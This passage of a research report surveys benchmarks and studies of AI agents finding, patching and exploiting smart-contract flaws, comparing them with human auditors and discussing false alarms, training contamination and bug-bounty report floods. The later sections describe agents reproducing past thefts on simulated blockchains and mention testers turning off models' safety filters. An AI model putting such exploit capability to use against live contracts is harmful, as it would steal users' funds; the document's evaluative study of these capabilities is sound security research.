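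The experiment by Gao and colleagues also gives a rough idea of how much chance affects the score of a single run. Opus 4.8 never opened a skill, yet its score rose by 2 flaws when skills were available. A DeepSeek model running in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, also opened none, and its score fell by 3. Seeing the skills' titles may have affected both agents, but most of the change was probably chance. By that measure, the smaller differences between scaffolds in the March tests mean very little. Gao and colleagues also ran the DeepSeek model with three scaffolds, and it found 32, 34 and 34 flaws. GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits, and its gain of 18 flaws is far too large to dismiss as chance.

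On Huang and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.5 also came first but scored only 37.5 percent. The agents received the address of a deployed contract instead of a folder of code, and about a fifth of the contracts had no published source. The scoring was also strict, requiring an agent to name both the function that needed fixing and the correct class of flaw. Agents often labeled accounting errors as price manipulation. GPT-5.5 named the right function in 50.8 percent of cases and the right class in 56.4 percent. Some of its reports that were scored as failures would still have helped a developer, because they named the right function but the wrong class of flaw.

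### Patching, with and without hints

The best agent at EVMbench's release patched 41.5 percent of the flaws it was given. GPT-5.2 patched 90.2 percent when the researchers told it which mechanism was broken, according to Peng and colleagues. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports a rise from 39 to 94 percent, apparently for the same model with more detailed hints. EVMbench's developers concluded that finding a flaw is harder than repairing it.

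On this basis, Peng and colleagues recommend that agents search large codebases for common mistakes, while human auditors contribute their knowledge of the protocol and discard false alarms. But EVMbench's hints came from the answer key, so they were always right, and an auditor who can say which mechanism is broken has already found the flaw. The experiment is good evidence that models can save time on repairs, but it doesn't show whether an auditor's vague or mistaken suspicion would help an agent search.

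The skills give better evidence on that question because they are general instructions that do not point to a particular project's flaw. GPT-5.5 still found 18 more flaws with them. Weaker models rarely opened the skills and gained little or nothing. Guidance can therefore help a model find flaws if the model is good enough to use it. But the skills concentrate on familiar dangers. About half cover reentrancy, while far fewer cover flash loans or attacks on a protocol's voting system. A developer's written description of what the protocol is supposed to do may help an agent more than another general checklist, though none of these experiments tested that.

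Huang and colleagues' results suggest that repairing a flaw is hard even after it has been found. Their agents were told the type of flaw, the function to fix and the transactions that carried out the theft, yet the best reported score was only about 23 percent of 94 contracts. A patch had to stop the original attack and still allow real past transactions by honest users.

| Model | Patches that stopped the attack | Patches that also kept normal use working |
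|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 1.1% |

Gemini stopped nearly every attack, but almost always with patches that also blocked ordinary users. On a live contract, such a patch could lock up customers' money, as the Parity accident did. EVMbench also requires the project's own tests to pass, but those tests cover only the cases the developers thought of. This probably explains part of the gap between 90 and 23 percent. The agents in Huang and colleagues' test also had only 30 minutes for each contract. A team that uses a model to repair a contract should replay past transactions against the new version before deploying it.

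### Training contamination

Training contamination means that a benchmark's answers were in a model's training data. About 36 of EVMbench's 40 codebases come from audits completed before August 2025, and competition reports are usually public. OpenZeppelin (2026) pointed out that training data runs to May 2025 for Opus 4.6 and to August 2025 for GPT-5.2. Cutting off internet access during the test does not help if the reports were already in the training data. Some EVMbench files carry a marker so that companies can leave them out of future training, but the original audit reports do not.

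The problem is worse for newer models. GPT-5.5 came out two months after EVMbench, so every answer could have been public before its release. Some of the improvement from 57 to 79 flaws may come from memorized answers.

Nobody has measured how large that share is. Peng and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of memorization. Their agents did better on the new thefts than on the old audits, the reverse of what contamination alone would produce. But the comparison is inconclusive, because thieves may find the easier flaws first, and each theft involved just one flaw. Almost every agent missed the flaws in Coinbase's wallet and Abracadabra, which came from competitions held in March 2024. Even if the models had read the competition reports, that was not enough for them to recognize the flaws in the code.

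Huang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that contamination matters. They compared models' scores on thefts from before 2025 with scores on 86 later ones, using the same task and scoring. Opus 4.7's detection rate fell from 36.3 to 20.9 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 39.1 to 26.7 percent. Scores for attacking and patching fell by only 2 to 6 points. One would expect this if the models had been trained on articles about the older thefts, since such articles would help a model name a flaw much more than write working code.

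Huang and colleagues say all 86 later thefts fall outside every model's training data. This is doubtful, because by OpenZeppelin's dates even the older Opus 4.6 had data up to May 2025. If the models had read about some of the later thefts too, the true effect of contamination could be larger than the measured drop. It could also be smaller, since developers may have learned to avoid simple mistakes by 2025, leaving only harder ones to exploit. Only repeated tests on new code can separate the two explanations, and each set of code is no longer a fair test once a model has been trained on it.

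### Disputed answers

A benchmark can also be wrong about which flaws are real. OpenZeppelin's researchers reviewed the part of EVMbench that dates from after August 2025 and rejected four flaws that it rates as highly serious. In their view, none of the four attacks works.

| Claimed flaw | OpenZeppelin's objection |
|---|---|
| An attacker drains a pool by repeating a withdrawal through reentrancy | The contract still subtracts every withdrawal in the end, and the whole transaction fails if they exceed the attacker's balance |
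| A payment voucher signed for one network also works on another | The signature includes the identity of the network |
| A subtraction below zero wraps around to a huge number and releases a deposit | The contract's version of Solidity aborts the transaction when this happens |
| A trader cancels one order twice and gets two refunds | The first cancellation erases the order's owner, so the second fails a check |

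If OpenZeppelin is right, an agent that correctly ignores all four loses 3.3 percentage points, and one that reports them gains points for false alarms. Removing the four would have little effect on the leading score. Opus 4.6's result in March would be between 45.7 and 49.1 percent, depending on how many of them it had reported. The order could easily change in the middle of the ranking, where one or two flaws separated several agents.

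The error rate in the rest of the benchmark is unknown. All four disputed flaws come from the Tempo audits, a small part of the collection. OpenZeppelin treats these flaws as a warning about data from public competitions, but it did not review most of EVMbench's competition flaws. OpenZeppelin also sells audits and was developing its own AI tools at the time, though its objections are specific enough for any Solidity programmer to check.

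OpenZeppelin recommends that benchmarks include only flaws with a working demonstration, have experts check them before publication, and provide a way to settle disputes. A benchmark built from real thefts, like that of Huang and colleagues, automatically meets the first recommendation because each attack worked. But it leaves out every flaw that an auditor found before it was exploited, including some that thieves might never have noticed.

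### Scoring false alarms

EVMbench does not count false alarms, so an agent could raise its detection score by reporting everything slightly suspicious. Gao and colleagues counted how many reports matched a known flaw. For GPT-5.5 without skills, 79 of 274 reports matched (28.8 percent), and for Opus 4.8, 62 of 308 matched (20.1 percent). Across all agents and settings, the share ranged from 8.5 to 33.1 percent.

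Some of the remaining reports are also correct. EVMbench lists only high-severity flaws that human auditors found, so a correct report of a lesser flaw, or of one the auditors missed, counts as a mismatch. GPT-5.5 filed about seven reports per codebase, of which two matched a listed flaw. A developer could check the other five in a day or two, which is little work before deploying code that may hold millions of dollars.

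Gulamov's CTFBench scores false alarms directly. It uses two sets of small contracts. Each contract in one set contains exactly one flaw that somebody planted, and the contracts in the other set are supposed to contain none. Every reviewer gets a detection rate for the planted flaws and a second score for false alarms:

overreporting index = false alarms on clean contracts ÷ lines of clean code

An AI model reads each report three times to decide whether it describes the planted flaw, and the benchmark averages the results. Gulamov plots the two scores on a chart, which separates a reviewer that finds nearly every flaw but raises many false alarms from one that raises few but misses many flaws. A single combined score could rate them equally. In the invented example below, both reviewers examine 100 flawed contracts and 10,000 lines of clean code.

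| | Noisy reviewer | Quiet reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 90 | 70 |
| False alarms | 100 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Overreporting index | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| False alarms expected in a 5,000-line project | 50 | 5 |

Suppose an expert charges $300 an hour and needs an hour to dismiss each false alarm. The noisy reviewer then costs $13,500 more on the 5,000-line project. If the project will hold $10 million and has a 5 percent chance of containing a flaw that would lose all of it, the extra 20 points of detection are worth 0.05 × 0.20 × $10 million, or $100,000. The noisy reviewer is then the better choice, if the expert is still paying attention by the fiftieth alarm. For a contract limited to $100,000, the extra detection is worth only $1,000, so the quiet reviewer is better.

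CTFBench's small contracts make the scoring clear, but they cannot test whether a reviewer would find flaws like those in Sequence, which appear only when many parts interact. The overreporting index also depends on the clean contracts having no flaws. If one has an unnoticed flaw, a reviewer who finds it gets a worse score.

Even a low rate of false alarms adds up when a tool makes many checks. *Tailored Prompts, Targeted Protection* (2026) describes a system with a separate prompt for each of 13 classes of flaw. On average, the prompts caught 92 percent of flawed code and correctly passed 85 percent of clean code. If all 13 prompts checked the same clean code and their errors were independent, at least one would raise a false alarm about 88 percent of the time.

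Using several models can find more flaws, but it can also produce more reports to check. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test by the company Echo on three open-source projects, none of them smart contracts. Three recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai produced 446 findings, which Echo cut to 121 after removing repeats, false alarms and problems that no attacker could reach. All three models found just one of the 121, and 100 were found by only one model. These were potential issues, so some may be harmless. The overlap was much greater for the easy flaws in the thefts studied by Peng and colleagues, where nearly every agent found the same six. A second model is therefore most useful for harder flaws, and a team that adds one should expect to check nearly as many new reports as the first model produced.

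## Human auditors and AI auditors compared on real work

A benchmark's list of known flaws usually comes from human auditors, so the humans automatically score 100 percent on it. An AI agent's score of 50 or 70 percent means little unless we know how many flaws people would miss in the same code. In November 2026, the security firm Dedaub published the most direct comparison so far. Its AI agents together found about half of the serious bugs that human auditors had reported in eight projects, plus 16 that the auditors had missed.

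### Developers reviewing flawed contracts

Developers who review code themselves miss many well-known flaws. In *A Mixed-Methods Study of Security Practices of Smart Contract Developers*, Sharma, Zhou and colleagues (2023) watched 29 Solidity developers review a small token contract with two planted flaws. The developers knew they were looking for security problems, had 25 minutes, and could use any tool or website.

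| Planted flaw | Developers who received it | Share who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | 15 | 53% |
| Missing access control | 14 | 43% |
| Call to another contract that ignores a failure | 15 | 40% |
| Integer overflow | 14 | 29% |

Sixteen of the 29 developers found at least one of the two flaws, and eight of those found both, for a total of 24 out of a possible 58, or 41 percent. Four developers reported flaws that did not exist. Only two of the ten with a year's experience or less found a flaw, compared with seven of the nine with more than three years, though the difference between experience groups was not statistically significant. Most developers read the code by hand, and only four used security tools, although Slither would probably have caught the reentrancy flaw.

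In a larger online test, 171 developers each reviewed a short piece of code with one flaw, and only 20.5 percent found it. Two thirds of the developers had more than three years' experience, so inexperience does not explain the low score. They worked unobserved for a chance to win a $100 gift card, so they probably tried less hard.

Reviewers may do even worse when nobody mentions security. In *Defying the Odds* (2024), 35 developers for Solana, another large blockchain, reviewed three files "as usual". Each file contained one security flaw among ordinary mistakes. None of the developers found all three security flaws, whereas 8 of the 29 developers in the smaller Solidity test found both of theirs. The Solana test had an extra flaw and used a different programming language, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference. But an ordinary review of a proposed change, like the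 one at Moonwell, is more like this test than like a dedicated search for flaws.

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 29 developers. Of these, 24 did not regard security as a top priority, partly because they expected auditors to find the problems later.

### What professional auditors find and miss

Auditors have far more time. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (2019) covers 23 audits by Trail of Bits, which took a median of four person-weeks (about 160 hours) and produced a median of ten findings. That is nearly 400 times as long as the developers had. *Exploring Security Practices of Smart Contract Developers* (Sharma, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the developer study, reports that an audit usually cost $30,000 to $40,000.

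The share of bugs this effort catches is hard to estimate because no one has a complete list of the bugs in real code. One way to get an idea is to have two teams audit the same code. Sherlock's *When Audits Go Head-to-Head* reports that the company's audit contests found, on average, three times as many issues as established firms that reviewed identical code. But Sherlock sells the contests and chose the examples, and a count of issues can include trivial ones. *Do We Agree on What an “Audit” Is?* examines 160 reports from 26 firms and finds that the firms differ widely in how they define the scope, label severity and check fixes. So two firms might report very different numbers of issues even if they noticed the same problems. There is still no good figure for how often two teams find the same serious bugs.

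Bugs found after an audit also give some evidence of how well audits work. Immunefi, which runs bug bounties for blockchain projects, reports that around 70 percent of its active programs disclose at least one high or critical bug each year, a rate that has barely changed in five years. The teams typically believed that audits had made their code secure. Some of the bugs may be in code that developers added after the audit, as happened at GMX, so the 70 percent is not a failure rate for audits.

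The growing use of AI has not visibly changed the mix of severities in audit findings. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) collected 23,818 public findings from 22 firms, dated January 2022 to March 2026. Critical and high-severity findings made up 15 to 17 percent of the total in every complete year. But that share would stay the same if AI doubled or halved the number of bugs at every severity, so it is weak evidence of whether the code has improved.

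### How developers use and trust AI

Solidity Team's *Solidity Developer Survey 2025* (2026), which collected answers in February and March 2026, found that 88 percent of respondents used AI tools at least monthly and 58 percent used them daily. Testing was the most common use, at 61 percent, while about half used AI for auditing and similar shares used it for writing and reviewing code. At least a tenth of respondents must therefore use AI both to write code and to test it, which risks repeating the same misunderstanding in both.

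In the Solidity Team's *Solidity Developer Survey 2025 Results* (2026), only 6 percent of respondents said they highly trusted AI-generated code, and 45 percent distrusted it to some degree. Among daily AI users, 36 percent distrusted it. The team points out this gap between adoption and trust. Distrust may be the safer attitude, since a developer who expects mistakes has a reason to look for them. The 38 respondents who highly trust the output may be a bigger concern, and 37 of them use AI every day.

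However, the survey asked what developers think of AI-written code, not how they check it. A developer can distrust a model and still deploy its code after a quick glance. Only about 600 people answered the AI questions, and the team recruited them through Solidity's own channels, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

### Dedaub's blind test

In 2023, AI models were too unreliable to compete with human auditors. Trail of Bits spent four months trying to build OpenAI's Codex into its audits and reported the outcome in *Codex (and GPT-4) can't beat humans on smart contract audits* (2023).

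Three and a half years later, the gap between human and AI auditors is much smaller. In *AI Smart Contract Audit*, Mansouri describes how Dedaub gave AI agents the code from eight audits it had already completed. Six projects were written in Solidity, one in Move (a language used on the Sui blockchain), and one for the TON blockchain. The projects ranged from a few hundred lines to more than 12,000, and each had taken two to four auditors between 4 and 30 working days. The auditors' reports listed 61 serious bugs, of which 8 were critical, 14 high and 39 medium.

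The agents saw neither the human reports nor any hints. Some setups were just a leading model given one short prompt asking for an audit. Others added checklists, or let a model sort the output of security scanners. The most elaborate were Dedaub's own pipelines, which map the protocol, run several searches in parallel and try to prove each bug before reporting it. Another AI model matched the agents' findings with the human reports. For each agent, Dedaub then sorted through the ten most severe findings per audit and checked by hand those rated medium or above.

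Dedaub ran the test in June 2026 and again about four months later with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The table gives the results for the six Solidity audits, which contained 22 serious bugs.

| | June 2026 | About four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Median setup | 23% (5 bugs) | 45% (10 bugs) |
| Best purpose-built agent | 40% | 60% |
| All agents together | 59% (13 bugs) | 73% (16 bugs) |

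The median setup's detection rate nearly doubled. Most of the gain came from the models themselves, because by autumn a single prompt to one of the newer models beat every pipeline Dedaub had tested in June.

Mansouri also argues that the gap between plain models and purpose-built agents is closing, but this is less clear. Plain models matched the median setup in both runs, and the best agent's lead over them shrank from 17 percentage points to 15. That two-point change is smaller than the 4.5 points that one bug out of 22 is worth. Dedaub had also rerun its heaviest pipeline, which scored highest, on only four of the six audits.

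In June, the agents as a group found 13 bugs and missed 9, while the median setup found 5. In the later run, the group found 16, including 3 of the 9 it had missed, and the median setup found 10. Running many agents therefore still helps, though less than before, since the group's lead over the median setup fell from 8 bugs to 6.

The results were much worse for one of the other languages.

| Project | Serious bugs in the human reports | Found by at least one agent |
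|---|---|---|
| Six Solidity audits | 22 | 16 (73%) |
| Move audit | 28 | 9 (32%) |
| TON audit | 11 | 7 (64%) |
| Total | 61 | 32 (52%) |

Of the 29 bugs that no agent found, 19 were in the Move audit. Without that audit, the agents' combined detection rate would be 70 percent instead of 52. The agents found 9 of the 28 Move bugs, up from 3 in June, and Mansouri suggests that newer models have had more training on such languages. A team writing in Move can still expect much less help from AI than the overall rate would imply.

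### Bugs found by people, by agents and by both

The agents found 32 of the bugs that the auditors had found, as well as 16 serious bugs that the auditors had missed. This brings the known total to 77.

| Severity | Known bugs | Found by auditors | Found by agents | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 8 (100%) | 6 (75%) | 6 |
| High | 16 | 14 (88%) | 13 (81%) | 11 |
| Medium | 53 | 39 (74%) | 29 (55%) | 15 |
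| Total | 77 | 61 (79%) | 48 (62%) | 32 |

The auditors' detection rate is at most 79 percent, because any bug that everyone missed would lower it. Treating an audit report as a complete list of bugs is therefore misleading. When only the bugs in the human reports are counted, the auditors found all of them and the agents found 52 percent.

People and agents did almost equally well on high-severity bugs. The gap in detection rates was widest for critical bugs, but there were only eight of those and the agents missed two. No agent found 29 of the bugs in the human reports. Of these, 24 were medium and five were critical or high. The medium bugs that AI misses tend to involve business logic, accounting and the protocol's specification. Some of the agents' apparent difficulty with medium bugs may also come from difficulty with Move, since at least 14 of the 19 bugs they missed in the Move audit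 were medium.

Nobody can count the bugs that both the auditors and the agents missed, but the overlap between their lists gives an estimate. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and checking how many marked fish appear in the next. The agents found 32 of the auditors' 61 bugs, or 52 percent. If they also found 52 percent of all the bugs, their 48 finds would imply a total of about 92, leaving about 15 undiscovered.

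That estimate assumes that the bugs the auditors found are a fair sample of all the bugs. They probably aren't, because some bugs are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. The agents would then do better on the bugs the auditors found than on the rest, and the number missed by both would be higher than 15. If people and agents were instead good at finding different kinds of bugs, the number would be lower. A third, very thorough review would find some of the missing bugs, but it would also tend to miss the ones that are hard for everyone.

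The comparison in the table is also uneven. Each project had one team of human auditors, while the agents' column combines the results of every setup. Someone who runs a single agent will get much less than 62 percent. But Dedaub reviewed only ten findings per agent in each audit, so the agents may have reported other real bugs further down their lists.

### How far to trust the result

Sixty-one bugs is a small sample, and Dedaub ran each agent only once. Finding 10 of 22 bugs is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 27 to 65 percent. The rise since June is more convincing than the exact figures, because both runs used the same code and almost every measure improved. But if any of the old reports were public, they might be in the newer models' training data.

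The figures on false alarms are harder to interpret. Of each agent's ten most severe findings per audit, an average of 4.5 matched the human report and about 1.1 were new serious bugs. The agents rated the rest as minor. That breakdown includes no serious findings that turned out to be wrong, which would be highly unusual for any reviewer. The 4.5 must also include minor bugs or repeats, because an agent with that average across eight audits would have 36 matches, more than the 32 serious bugs that all the agents found together.

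Dedaub sells audits, so Mansouri's conclusion that AI should not audit contracts alone suits its business. But the firm also disclosed, against its own interest, 16 serious bugs that its auditors had missed. The conclusion is reasonable, since all the agents together still missed two critical bugs.

The test doesn't measure how well people and AI work together, because the original audits took place before Dedaub's auditors used AI. The two lists combined contain 77 bugs, but a real team might find fewer. Auditors who read an agent's report first might look less carefully at the parts it marks as safe, or lose time on false alarms. A team might also find more if the agent caught the routine flaws, giving the auditors more time to study the protocol's rules.

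The order in which human auditors and AI tools work may matter. In a trial covering 29 audits, Nethermind had its auditors finish their manual review before running the firm's AI tool to look for anything they had missed. This order keeps the tool from influencing the manual review and makes its additional finds easy to count. The design cannot show whether auditors become less careful when they know a tool will check their work. Testing that would require randomly assigning audits to teams with and without AI, then comparing what each team missed.

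### What a review costs

A single prompt to a leading model cost Dedaub roughly $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines of code, while the heaviest pipeline cost about $756. Human review costs far more. At an assumed $300 an hour, two auditors working full time for four days (64 hours) would cost $19,200, and four auditors working for 30 days would cost $288,000.

The heaviest pipeline costs at least 34 times as much as a single prompt, but the difference is only about $740 per 10,000 lines of code. If the pipeline really raises the share of serious bugs found by 15 percentage points, the extra cost is well worth paying for any contract that holds millions of dollars.

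Checking an agent's findings can easily cost more than running it. The software company Elastic estimates that a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to assess a typical report to its bug bounty program. At that rate, ten findings take 5 to 10 hours, or $1,500 to $3,000 at $300 an hour. Nethermind reports that its AuditAgent produced 3,230 false alarms on the 40 codebases in EVMbench before the tool checked its own findings, and 798 afterward. Before the check, each codebase had about 81 false alarms, which would take 40 to 81 hours to dismiss. Afterward, each had about 20, which would take 10 to 20 hours. Spending more on computing to remove false alarms is therefore worthwhile even when it finds no additional bugs.

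### AI in audit contests

*Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways to pay auditors, either a fixed fee or payment only for the vulnerabilities they find. Contests and bug bounties use the second method, and they test AI on code whose flaws nobody has yet listed.

Results vary widely. Cecuro (2026) ran five agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 in three live contests, without special tools or prompts. They produced 93 findings, and Cecuro judged none of them valid. The same model had found 45.6 percent of the flaws in EVMbench. Some of the contest code may have had fewer easy flaws left, because projects often enter contests after an ordinary audit. Cecuro also sells a specialized product that competes with general-purpose agents. Its claim that general-purpose AI finds nothing valid in real code is far too broad for a test of one model in three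 contests. Dedaub's later run also used much newer models.

Zellic's *Introducing V12* presents the opposite case. The security firm credits its AI auditor with 39 findings in its own audits, in contests and in contracts elsewhere. It says the tool matches or beats most junior auditors, but does not present it as a substitute for an audit. These figures, too, come from a seller, and a count of successes is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms and the amount of code the tool examined.

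AI has also found previously unknown flaws in live contracts. Xiao and colleagues had two models search 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known vulnerabilities, and both models found two new flaws. The researchers tested the attacks only on simulated blockchains. The yield was low, but someone searching for any exploitable contract can ignore the rest. An auditor has to find every serious bug in one contract, which is why Mansouri considers bug bounties an easier job for AI than audits.

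People also submit many invalid reports. *SPECA* (2026) describes a four-week contest, with a $2 million prize pool, to find flaws in 11 programs that run the Ethereum network. Participants submitted 366 reports, and 101 of them (28 percent) were valid. An AI tool with three false reports for every correct one would have a similar share of valid reports.

### The surge in bug bounty reports

Bug bounty reports more than doubled across the industry after the release of more advanced models and tools in February 2026, according to HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave*. HackerOne is the largest bug bounty platform and covers software of all kinds. It says some of the AI-assisted reports are valuable, but others are duplicates or impossible to verify.

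The increase does not necessarily mean that reports have become worse. *AI Bug Bounty in 2026*, a blog post, says that submissions to HackerOne rose by 76 percent in the year to March, while the share describing real vulnerabilities stayed at 25 percent. The post concludes that the increase is almost entirely noise, but its own figures contradict this. A program that used to receive 1,000 reports, 250 of them valid, would now receive 1,760, 440 of them valid. That is 190 more reports of real bugs and 570 more false or useless ones to reject.

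Individual projects can fare much worse. Submissions to Cosmos Labs, which develops software for a network of blockchains, rose by 900 percent, to between 20 and 50 a day, according to *AI flood drives surge in bogus crypto bug bounty reports* (Gülen, 2026). If each takes 30 to 60 minutes to assess, the total is 10 to 50 hours of work a day, enough to occupy between one and six engineers full time. A small team can't keep up, and a real warning may sit unread behind dozens of false ones.

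The Ethereum Foundation found that most of the reports from its bug-hunting agents were wrong, duplicate or out of scope. Its *Triage is the product* (2026) treats this as normal and concentrates on rejecting bad reports quickly. If a report survives the first look, the foundation checks whether a real attacker could reach the bug in a normal setup and compares the cost of an attack with the damage it would do. The foundation also keeps a list of problems it has already fixed or rejected, because otherwise the agents keep reporting them.

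When the agents search mature, heavily audited code, almost none of their findings pass these checks. That could mean that few bugs remain or that the agents cannot find the ones that do, and the rejection rate alone is not enough to tell which.

Companies also use AI to sort the reports. Elastic examines only those that HackerOne's AI has passed on for validation, then runs its own AI checks before a person makes the final decision. This saves a lot of time, but people at Elastic might never see a report that the first filter wrongly rejects. A team with money at stake should therefore have someone read at least a sample of the rejected reports.

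Another solution is to stop paying for reports. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, removed their cash rewards after a flood of reports describing invented vulnerabilities. By April 2026 the lead developer no longer considered such reports a problem, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back above 15 percent. This would be riskier for a smart contract, because someone who finds a flaw can steal the contract's money instead of reporting the flaw. Immunefi's median payout for a critical bug is $20,000, already far less than many contracts hold.

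## Experiments on attack, and how much time defenders have

A flaw that every reviewer missed does no harm until somebody exploits it. How long that takes depends on how many people can find the flaw and write a working attack, and on how much the search costs. Researchers estimate both by having AI agents attack copies of real contracts on private blockchains, where no real money can move. Agents have reproduced many past thefts this way, often for a few dollars each. But across tests, the best agent's success rate has ranged from zero to 100 percent, depending on the model, the targets and the test conditions.

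### Reproducing past thefts

In December 2025 Xiao and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets the contract's source code, a private copy of the blockchain and 60 minutes. It passes if it ends with at least 0.1 ether (or 0.1 BNB, the coin of Binance Smart Chain) more than it started with. Ten models, each given eight attempts per contract, together reproduced 207 of the thefts (51 percent) and took a simulated $550.1 million.

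Many of those thefts happened before the models' training data ended, and the contracts come from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of working reproductions of past attacks. A model could have seen some of the answers, so Xiao and colleagues reported separately on the 34 contracts that thieves had exploited after the training cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together reproduced the thefts from 19 of these, worth up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 had a later cutoff. Only 20 of the 34 thefts came after it, and the model reproduced 13 of those.

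Two of the 19 contracts accounted for 92 percent of the $4.6 million total. Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million, $3.5 million of it from a single flaw. GPT-5 exploited the same flaw but took only $1.12 million. A success rate would not show that difference, which would matter to a thief. But a total that comes mostly from one contract is a poor guide to how much a model would take from the next contract.

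Xiao and colleagues go too far in concluding that current agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain exploits. Their benchmark excludes thefts through stolen keys and deceived employees, which cost more that year than faulty contracts did. The agents could reproduce many contract thefts, but these were worth $4.6 million, about half a percent of OWASP's total for contract losses in 2025.

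### Searching contracts that nobody has robbed

In a benchmark of past thefts, every contract is known to contain a flaw, which gives the agent an advantage. Xiao and colleagues removed that advantage in October 2025 by having agents search 2,849 new tokens, each with at least $1,000 available for trading. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 found two flaws, and attacks on them earned $3,694 in simulation. Running GPT-5 on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract.

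That leaves a profit of $218, which would not cover the value of a thief's time. But the profit could easily have been larger. One of the two flaws was worth about $2,500 on the day of the test and would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take. The search is also getting cheaper. Xiao and colleagues estimate that the amount of text a Claude model has to process for a successful attack fell by roughly two thirds in six months.

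The developers of one of the two contracts did not answer a warning, and an anonymous volunteer rescued the money. The researchers could find no way to contact the developer of the other. Four days after the agent found the flaw in that contract, a real attacker exploited it and took about $1,000. More time would not have helped much, because nobody who knew about the flaw could reach the developer.

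### The update of May 2026 and later models

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's second round of tests. The tests used 12 thefts reported after January 1, 2026, a date later than the training cutoff of every model compared. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations, reproduced all 12 within eight attempts each and took a simulated $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million.

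The models differed on two of the 12 thefts. Only Mythos Preview reproduced the Makina theft, and only Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced the theft from Truebit, the five-year-old contract with an integer overflow. The real thief took $26.2 million from Truebit, so that contract probably accounted for most of the $35 million.

Cheng and colleagues calculate that the simulated earnings of Anthropic's models have doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, compared with every 1.1 months before it. But when one contract holds most of the money, earnings jump when a model first solves it, so the doubling time partly depends on when that happens. The 12 out of 12 result is firmer, though the sample is still small. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would solve all 12 about one time in twenty.

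Later models are probably at least as capable, but no comparable figure exists for them. Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the company's strongest released models for cyber tasks overall, but the tests it names involve browsers and other ordinary software, not smart contracts.

Huang and colleagues tested the models available by June 2026 more broadly. They gave agents 200 past thefts, told them the type of flaw and the function that contained it, and allowed 30 minutes. The score is the agent's profit as a share of the real thief's, capped at 100 percent.

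| Model | Average score | Cost per theft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | $2.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | $4.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.6% | $0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | $14.92 |

DeepSeek's model came within about 7 points of the best score for less than a sixth of the price, so a thief on a small budget gives up little performance. GPT-5.5 scored 39.8 percent on attacks rated easy, 50.5 percent on medium ones and 33.2 percent on hard ones, so difficulty gave contracts only limited protection. The benchmark defines hard attacks as those that should take more than two hours to write. Huang and colleagues turned off the models' safety filters where they could, so the models might refuse some requests from an ordinary customer.

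### No profitable attack in 110 attempts

The March 2026 re-evaluation of EVMbench produced the opposite result. Peng and colleagues tested five agents on the 22 thefts that had happened since mid-February. In each case, the agent had up to six hours to attack, without hints, a copy of the blockchain from just before the theft. None of the 110 attempts made a profit, even though the best agent found the flaw in 65 percent of cases when it only had to report it.

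Some agents spent most of their time reading code and checking balances without settling on a plan. Others gave up after several failed transactions, or could not put together the steps for a profitable attack.

| | SCONE-bench, December 2025 | Re-evaluation, March 2026 | SCONE-bench update, May 2026 | CyberChainBench, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 20 thefts after the model's cutoff | 22 thefts after mid-February 2026 | 12 thefts from 2026 | 200 thefts from 2020 to 2026 |
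| Agent told what and where the flaw is | No | No | No | Yes |
| Separate attempts per theft | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1, with repeated checks |
| Best agent's model | Claude Opus 4.5 | None succeeded | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
| Result | 13 of 20 | 0 of 22 | 12 of 12 | 43.7% of the thieves' profit |

Part of the gap between March and May comes from a stronger model, Mythos Preview, which Peng and colleagues did not have. Model strength can't explain the gap between December and March, because one of the five failing agents ran Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than the model that had reproduced 13 of 20 thefts in December. Most of that gap must come from differences between the tests.

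AI models succeed in attacking smart contracts much more often when they can try again. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, a system that lets a model write an attack, run it on a private blockchain, read the errors and retry. Gervais and Zhou tested it with six models on 36 past thefts. The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded on its first try in 13.9 percent of runs and within five tries in 54.2 percent. Repeating the whole run raised the number of thefts it reproduced from 18 to 23.

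But the number of attempts is not enough to explain a score of zero. The highest success rate per attempt that is reasonably consistent with 0 out of 110 is about 2.7 percent. At that rate, at least one of eight independent attempts would succeed only about 20 percent of the time.

The help that the agents received probably mattered more. In SCONE-bench, an agent starts with a million coins, a summary of the contract's balances and a tool that finds the best way to exchange one token for another. Peng and colleagues' agents had to arrange the money for the attack themselves, and Opus 4.6 made nothing. In Huang and colleagues' test, where it was told which function was faulty, it averaged 37.4 percent of the real thieves' profit. On EVMbench's attack tasks, the most detailed hints raised GPT-5.2's score from 62.5 to 95.8 percent.

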